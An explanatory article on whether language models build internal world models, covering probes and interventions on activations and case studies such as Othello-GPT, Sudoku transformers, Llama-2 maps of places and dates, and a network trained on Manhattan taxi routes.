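# How faithfully language models represent the world, and how prompts shape what they say about it

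## What does it mean for a language model to represent the world?

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People ask them about geography, medicine, law and the news, and the answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Some researchers think the network superficially mimics its training data, while others think it builds an internal picture of whatever the data describe, which they call a *world model*. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

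### How a prompt becomes an answer

Someone might ask a language model, "Which lies further north, Rome or New York?" Rome does, by a bit more than one degree of latitude, though New York's cold winters lead many people to guess otherwise. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it answers: the question, any earlier conversation, attached documents, and instructions from the company that runs the service.

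Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". Each token gets a long list of numbers, often several thousand. In a transformer, the design behind most current assistants, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel. If h stands for the lists as they enter a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

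h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at the word "north" can influence the numbers at the end of the question. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately and often retrieves facts. Each step adds its result to the existing numbers, so information from an early layer can persist to a late one. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. Any internal picture of Rome and New York that contributes to the answer must be encoded in these activations.

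After the last layer, one more function turns the activations at the final position into a score s for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T is the "temperature", which the operator chooses. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, "Rome" with a score of 2 and "New" with a score of 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 73% and 27%, and at T = 0.5 about 88% and 12%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one. If the model were asked the same question a thousand times at T = 1, about 270 of its answers would begin with "New", although the activations that produced the scores would be the same every time. Very unlikely tokens are occasionally drawn too. *World Modeling in Transformers*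 (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) traced 6% of the illegal turns made by a model of Manhattan taxi routes to such draws, in which the model had given illegal turns a total probability below 0.001.

Training sets the adjustable numbers in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Post-training* shapes the result into an assistant. In one common method, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

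Williams argues that the two training stages select for different things. Pretraining favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. When a company asks reviewers to rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, the reviewers favour some answers because they are true, or at least because the reviewers think they are.

### From the latitudes to the reader's opinion

Three links connect the actual latitudes of the two cities to a user's beliefs about them: from the world to the model's internal representation, from that representation to what the model asserts, and from the assertion to what the user believes. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

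A model's representation of the world may itself be wrong. A model trained on far more text about New York's blizzards than about its coordinates might represent the city as being at the same latitude as Paris, when it is actually farther south. Its output would then be false even if it matched the representation exactly.

Or the activations may place both cities correctly and the model may still answer "New York". Williams imagines a model whose prompt suggests a writer with a poor grasp of geography. Such a model could start from the correct facts and then shift its answer away from them, because a wrong answer is the more probable continuation. Random sampling can also produce a wrong answer. Conversely, a model with no map of any kind could answer "Rome" because a quiz page in its training data contained that sentence. A single answer therefore doesn't show whether the model represents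 the locations correctly. To distinguish what a model represents from what it says, researchers have to examine both. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares the two item by item for questions about whether one thing causes another, using a reading of the activations and the model's ordinary yes or no from the same run.

Whether an answer is believed also depends on the reader. One user sees "Rome", thinks of snow in Central Park and dismisses the answer, while another sees "New York" with an invented latitude and accepts it. This difference in trust lies outside the network, and only experiments on readers can measure it.

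### A definition of "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) likens the modern version to a computational snow globe and adds that no one can agree on the details. In one common usage, a world model is a system that predicts what will happen next. The survey *World Models* (2026) covers language models that do this by writing out a description of the next state. Li and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which concerns only whether a network represents the current state of the world and leaves out the effects of actions.

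Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, a network turns the image into commands for the motors, and the activations sit somewhere in between. Now take a floor plan and mark the robot's position on it. The marked plan is a drastically simplified state of the room, and the network contains a world model if a simple function can read that same state from the activations. Write w for a state of the room, α for the camera, f₁ for the part of the network that produces the activations, g for the readout, and φ for the simplification that a person would make by looking at the room and marking the plan. The condition is

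φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The mark on the plan must land in the same place, or close to it, whether we get there directly from the room or through the camera and the network. "Simple" usually means linear, so that g is a weighted sum of activations. Without a limit like this, the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could work out the robot's position even if the network had not.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no comparably simple function could read the same state directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of some geography and of the relation between countries and capitals, so a map that a researcher finds in the activations may already be present in those counts. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no comparably simple function could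 read the state from the output either. This excludes cases such as a network that outputs latitudes, which has to represent them somewhere.

The remaining condition is that the output depends on the represented state, which makes the world model *causal*. Activations could fail this condition by splitting into two parts, one holding an accurate floor plan and the other supplying everything the motors respond to. The plan would then not affect the output.

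All of this concerns what happens inside the network. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues still think it unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. For the two cities, the simplified state would be the latitude of each, the readout would be a weighted sum of activations, and the model's choice of which city to name would show the dependence.

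### Structural match and use

Philosophers of mind have reached a similar pair of conditions by asking what makes a brain state *about* something. Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an internal structure can represent an external one when relations among its parts mirror relations among the external things, and when the system uses that match to perform its tasks. The usual example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, and in several models of route planning the rat uses those connections to find a short path to a goal.

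Almost any structure mirrors almost any other of the same size if the items can be paired freely enough, so a match alone does little to show that one represents the other. Williams gives the example of a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would use that match to explain how the frog catches flies. Whether a structure represents something therefore depends mostly on how the system uses it, and Williams sets two conditions for this. Later processing has to be sensitive to the internal relation, which it isn't to slight differences of colour between neurons, for instance. The system's success at its tasks also has to depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one.

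The demand about success is hard to apply to language models because a model's good answers about cities might come from a match with their real positions or from a match with the way people write about them, and the two usually coincide. They differ where common word pairs mislead. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting the activations to improve one match at a time and seeing which adjustment improves performance more.

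What counts as an improvement depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would still be the right output for a model that had only been pretrained, because its task is to give the probable continuation, but it would be a mistake for a model that post-training had pushed towards true answers. Li and colleagues' definition requires the output to depend on the internal state, but does not require that dependence to explain any success.

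### Probes and interventions

To find out whether the activations contain something like latitude, a researcher trains a *probe*. The researcher runs the model on sentences that name several hundred cities, saves the activations from one layer, fits a weighted sum of them that predicts each city's latitude, and tests it on cities left out of the fitting. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers have also used probes to look for parts of speech, people's birth years and, in a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, the position on the board.

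Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score, such as 87.8, can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores. Probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. To account for memorisation, researchers can use a control task, which gives each word a random label so that a probe can do well only by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complicated probes low selectivity, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

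Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the language model, not that the model uses it, because the researcher trains the probe separately and for a different purpose. Belinkov reviews two experiments that support this. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied and so could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from a model's activations and found that removing information a probe could predict well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

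Removing information in this way is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. If a model uses the latitude that a probe reads, shifting Rome's latitude ten degrees south in the activations should change the answer to "New York". Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. Any large enough disturbance may alter the output, so it is sensible to also make changes of the same size in random directions as a comparison, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

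Interventions also have weaknesses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two that earlier work had found. The removal can be incomplete, so that the model still recovers the property, or it can damage other properties that are correlated with the target. For example, deleting latitude might well delete some information about climate too. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), removing two features that the correct answer was known to depend on had no effect on the model's classifications, apparently because the removed part was tiny compared with the whole representation.

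An intervention can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction in the activations that changes the model's answer. If a probe's direction fails to steer the model in that setting, the problem is with the probe, and the failure does not show that the model lacks a usable representation. So a positive result from a well-controlled intervention is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

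A map can pass all of these tests and still omit most of the world, or only partly determine the model's output. The floor plan omits the colour of the sofa, and the unit that tracked favourable reviews did not determine which character came next. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a world model inside ChatGPT that completely determines its output. For general-purpose systems they expect at most *local* world models, which operate only on some subjects or in some contexts. A model could hold accurate latitudes for the capitals of Europe, use them whenever a question compares two capitals, and have no latitudes for the villages of Chad. Even where a network uses a faithful map, it may combine it with rules of thumb that sometimes give a different answer.

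## Does training on text alone produce an internal model of the world?

During pretraining, a language model receives only text, without a camera, a body, or labels marking which words stand for cities. Some linguists and computer scientists argued that a system trained this way could not learn what the text was about, however much it received. Others replied that predicting text well might require an internal model of whatever produced the text. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on board games and puzzles, where researchers know the full state of the "world" at every step. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is harder to interpret.

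### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known version of the sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and define *meaning* as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The intention usually concerns something outside language, as when someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open. Training data consisting only of form contains only one side of this relation, so they argue that no learner could recover the other side from it.

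They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, which knows no English but is very good at statistics, taps the cable and over time learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. A notices nothing during small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A wrote about similar things. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful only because A read meaning into them.

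Bender and Koller argue that more data would not help, because the messages never include the coconuts themselves. They make the same point about a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's output, and is then asked to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning, but said it would no longer be learning from form alone.

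A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to models of the world. They called a language model a stochastic parrot, a system that strings together forms from its training data according to probabilities about how they combine. They argued that nothing it writes rests on an intention to communicate, an idea of what the reader is thinking or a model of the world, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a good reason to doubt that the model has intentions or a picture of its reader. It is less clear why the same reason would rule out a world model, in the sense of an internal structure that matches the world and affects the output. The octopus might be unable to pick a coconut out of a row of objects and still have worked out, from years of messages, where everything on A's island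 is.

Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. Post-training adds people's judgements of answers, and many current models receive images. AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics in 2026, but that capability does not by itself show how they work, so it cannot settle whether they have an internal model of the world.

### What text retains of the world

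Suppose A often mentions how many minutes it takes to walk from one place on the island to another. With 50 places there are 1,225 pairs. If the ground is flat and A walks at a steady pace, all 1,225 times follow from the positions of the 50 places, which take only 100 numbers to record. An octopus that stored the positions would have less to remember and could also predict the time for a pair A had never mentioned. It wouldn't know which way was north, and its map might be a mirror image of the real one, but the distances would be right.

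*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes two hypotheses. A language model might learn a massive collection of correlations with no coherent model behind them, or it might compress its training data by learning a compact model of the process that generated the data. The second hypothesis is the general version of the island example, which shows why such a model could improve predictions. The example does not show that training would produce the map, since a network might also do quite well with thousands of partial regularities about particular pairs of places.

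### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, each a single token for a square, such as E3. The training data contained no board, rules or colours, and nothing to indicate that E3 is next to E4. The researchers generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so the network had to predict legal moves rather than clever ones.

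On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, the team trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%.

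The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. The colour of a disc is harder to work out, because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A small two-layer network used as the probe had an error rate of 1.7% on the seventh layer's activations. A probe this flexible can compute some of the answer itself, but its error rate on the untrained network was still about 26%. Training had evidently put the position into the activations, though apparently not in a simple form.

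The team then took a position with, for example, a white disc on E6, and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified that disc as black. They repeated this in five successive layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. The adjustments reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have memorised which moves follow those positions, because they never occur in its training data.

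Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"), and not as black or white. This makes sense for its task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in these terms. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc is then

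c = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t separates the black cases from the white ones, so a linear probe for colour fails even when m and t are both easy to read. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication.

Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time in the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler intervention, changing a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations in each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc left 0.02. Because linear probes worked, Othello-GPT also met the stricter definition of a world model, which requires a simple readout.

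The network doesn't rely only on the represented board to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could first be read correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts here, because most empty squares are legal late in the game. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use both.

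Some of the individual steps are now known too. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the activation of each neuron (a single unit in an MLP) from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation (an R² above 0.7). Some of these neurons responded when a particular square became legal along a particular diagonal. Switching off the neurons for one such line hurt the model's predictions of moves made legal by that line about five to ten times as much as its predictions of moves made legal by another line. But outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, so other parts of the network must contribute as well.

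### Chess, Sudoku and conflicting rules

The Othello work grew out of a 2021 study of chess by Toshniwal and colleagues. They trained language models on lists of chess moves and inferred from the accuracy of the predictions that the models kept track of the board. They didn't look for the board in the activations, but Karvonen did in 2024 and found it. The Othello finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

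The Othello and chess networks represented the board square by square, as a person would describe it. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a different kind of representation for Sudoku, where each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it completely solved 97.5% of new ones. Probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time, but the 243 probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers.

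The rules of Sudoku explain the difference. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box, so a solver that keeps track of these 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) doesn't need a separate record of each cell's contents. Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained probes for whether a digit could still go in a given cell, and the directions of these probes support this reading. If each direction were the sum of three independent parts, one each for the row, column and box, the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one group and 2/3 if they share two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and the average for cells with no group in common was close to zero.

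The network also used these directions. In 300 positions, the researchers altered the activations to indicate that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell the network was about to fill. This changed the network's top choice in 99% of cases. Probing only the cells would have suggested that the network had a mediocre representation of the board, much as the first linear probes did for Othello. A probe may fail just because the researcher looked for the state in a different form from the one the network uses.

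Each of these networks learned a single set of rules, but ordinary text comes from many sources that contradict each other. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) therefore trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a capture removes the trapped discs from the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own pieces. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

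The networks largely shared one representation of the board across games. Altering a position in one variant with probe directions from ordinary Othello changed the predictions almost as accurately as using that variant's own directions. For the scrambled game, the two sets of directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation of all the directions in a layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure on random directions reached only 0.68, so the network had learned the same structure for both games but encoded it in different directions.

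Many opening sequences are legal in two variants of a game but lead to different positions. Chawla and colleagues found that the networks used the same representation for both variants where the rules agreed and separate ones where they conflicted. A signal in the middle layers indicated which variant was being played, and changing it changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

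There is strong evidence that predicting the next symbol can give a small network trained on games an internal state that matches the state of the game and controls the output. Researchers have confirmed this in several games with both probes and interventions. This contradicts the general claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can't have a model of what produced them. It doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's narrower point, since nothing connects Othello-GPT's "mine" to a physical disc. Games are also a very favourable case, because a list of moves determines the position exactly and never contains a falsehood. A novel set in New York, by contrast, contains little information about where the city is, and some web pages are wrong.

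### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark studied the question in the Llama-2 models of 2023, which were trained on ordinary text. Newer models have long since surpassed these, but most later arguments about maps inside language models start from Gurnee and Tegmark's results. They collected six sets of names with known positions in space or time. The largest had 39,585 places around the world, and another had 37,539 historical figures with the years of their deaths. They ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes on those activations to predict either latitude and longitude or the year.

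When tested on names held out of its training, the probe for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate. Asking for the location in the prompt, rather than just giving the name, made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

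Gurnee and Tegmark themselves noted that a probe could produce such a map even if the model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and place every city at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they left one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to ours. The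 result could be similar, however, if the model recorded only broader groupings, such as regions that cross borders.

They also intervened on a neuron in Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family, whose activation tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values. The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, and they compared the effect with that of nine random neurons in the same layer. So the output depends on this neuron to some extent. But the test covered only one neuron and three titles, far fewer cases than the thousands of altered positions in the Othello experiments.

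### How much is already in the word counts?

Word counts also contain a rough map, partly because people write about cities such as Marseille and Lyon in the same articles. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how good this map is, using the same names as Gurnee and Tegmark. He gave the probe *static word vectors* instead of activations. A static word vector is a list of numbers computed once for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". The vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words.

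With three sets of such vectors, the R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death. The Llama-2 models had reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. Simple word statistics therefore recover half or more of the variation in where places are, and language models recover considerably more. Some of the words behind this were easy to interpret. The vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities.

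Barenholtz then examined what the language model did better. Guessing the average position of the places in a country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than any Llama-2 model scored. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model represents where each place is or only which country it is in. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Llama-2-7B was also better at placing historical figures in the right century, but nothing Barenholtz tested could order people within a century to any useful degree.

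Another of his results is more favourable to the language model. He subtracted from the activations everything predictable from the country and trained a new probe on what remained. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe, trained on the whole world, had apparently learned mainly to tell countries apart and missed some of the local geography. When he also subtracted what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore contains a fair amount of local geography that these word vectors lack.

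Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places with the same name, such as the 31 Washington Counties in the United States, so Barenholtz also tried vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles. These predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places, and they predicted years of death as well as Llama-2-7B did. The median location error was 2,450 km for the article vectors and 760 km for the language model. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because they come with the right place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place names.

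Every system tested failed when a whole continent was left out, including Llama-2-7B, whose predictions were then less accurate than always guessing the average position. These failures do not prove that the systems have no internal map.

A model could have a coherent internal map, but a probe trained without any American cities would still be unable to convert that part of the map into longitudes. When whole periods of history were left out of the training data for the probes, the probe on Llama-2-7B predicted dates slightly better than guessing the average year would (an R² of 0.19), and the probe on the static vectors did worse than that guess.

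The same doubt applies to newer commercial systems that turn texts into vectors. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, and found that sorting texts by their position on it gave a fairly accurate chronological order. The texts included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. Presidents in 1990 and 2015 talked about different things, so vocabulary alone might produce much of this order.

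Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word counts can produce such shapes. They observed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. If P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is how often i and j appear together, then

P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij)

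where d_ij is the distance between the two months in the calendar and C is some function of that distance. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts consist of waves. For month number m, the two largest components are proportional to

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which places the twelve months on a circle. Smaller components go round two, three or more times a year and add ripples. Years of history form a curve with two ends, from which a linear probe can read the date, and each further wave makes the reading more precise. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

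The circle also remained, at moderate vector sizes, when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, vary with the time of year, and they are enough to recover the months' order. A sceptic can point out that the circle needs nothing more than word counts. But the word counts have this pattern because the year has seasons, which is what the sceptics' opponents meant by structure that the world leaves in text. Since a model can learn both statistics and structure from the world, it is more useful to ask how detailed the structure is and whether the model relies on it when ordinary associations suggest the wrong answer. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location differs from what their names suggest. A village with a German name in southern Chile would be one.

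The evidence supports a more limited conclusion for large language models than for the game networks. Llama-2's activations contain approximate locations for places and approximate dates for people, in more detail than static word vectors do, and at least one neuron that tracks dates affects what the model writes. Much of the probes' accuracy comes from identifying the right country or century, which does not require an internal map or timeline. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, so his comparison does not show how much more geographic detail today's far larger models contain.

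## How accurate are these internal models, and does the model use them?

A street map is a finite list of intersections and streets, so researchers can check a network's internal version of it item by item. The most closely studied case is a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One team concluded from the routes it produced that it had no coherent map. Two years later, another team examined its activations and found a nearly complete map. The two teams' measurements are compatible, and why their conclusions differ matters whenever people use a model's answers to judge how well it represents the world.

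### What the taxi routes suggested

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them, given as compass directions such as N, NW and E. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths, and on random walks.

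All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn at least about 99% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has an internal map, because many different situations allow the same moves. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which the players completely fill a very tall board. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

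They therefore tested longer sequences of turns. Their *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both. It counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. Their *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The random-walk network was nearly perfect at distinction but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression. The other two networks scored 0.10 or less for compression and found at most a quarter of the distinguishing continuations.

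The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a few random errors could explain this, they altered turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

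The networks also handled detours poorly. When the researchers gave each turn a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, only 51% of the random-walk network's trips were valid. For the network trained on shortest routes, random detours at 10% of turns reduced valid trips to 8%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

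### The map inside the network

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the random-walk network's activations from many rides at that point and subtracted the overall average. The result is a direction in activation space that represents the intersection. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. On new rides, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

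They then tested whether the network used these directions, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal, and intersection T is also one move from the goal but requires a different turn. They subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. If the network uses its represented position, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the goal. The edit worked in at least one situation for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and in more than half of the situations for 94.0%. In a sample of 200 situations, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

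The network also represents which intersections the streets connect. The researchers added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes trained to predict the next intersection were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. This evidence is good, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

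Beckmann and colleagues found a circular pattern in the network's activations that encodes the direction of the taxi's destination. They call it a goal compass. When they held it at a chosen bearing, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Legal turns and progress towards the goal thus depend on different parts of the network's internal model.

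### Superposition and wrong turns

If the map is this good, the illegal turns need another explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how the network stores intersections. Its activations at each position are a list of 1,600 numbers, and a space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. The network has to store more than 4,500 intersections, each with its own direction, so the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. They overlap more than they need to, because 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions.

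Superposition saves space at the cost of interference. Let u_i be the direction for intersection i, with length 1, and a_i the strength with which it is active. The activations are then roughly the sum of all the a_i u_i, and a reading for intersection j gives

u_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (u_i · u_j)

The sum on the right is the interference. It would be zero if all directions were at right angles to each other. In the taxi network, the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, an overlap of about 0.67. If the true intersection is active with strength 1, its neighbour reads about 0.67, although the taxi isn't there. The gap between the two readings is about 0.33. If the true signal falls by half, so does the gap, and less noise can then make the wrong intersection read highest.

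Intersections that overlap tend to have the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which turns are legal at each. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group. They call this *affordance packing*. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal. It also uses several recent points on the route to work out its position, so it can often recover before the mistake matters.

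Training makes this arrangement likely because it rewards only predicting the next turn. In a smaller network that the team followed through training, directions in the network's internal representations encoded the legal turns before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another. The network apparently learned to identify the kind of intersection before it learned to identify the specific one.

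The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were much harder than the training rides, with the start and destination typically 32 moves apart rather than 9. In the reanalysis, 8.5% of these harder rides contained an illegal turn. The signal for the current intersection became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the harder rides but 0.1% of familiar ones.

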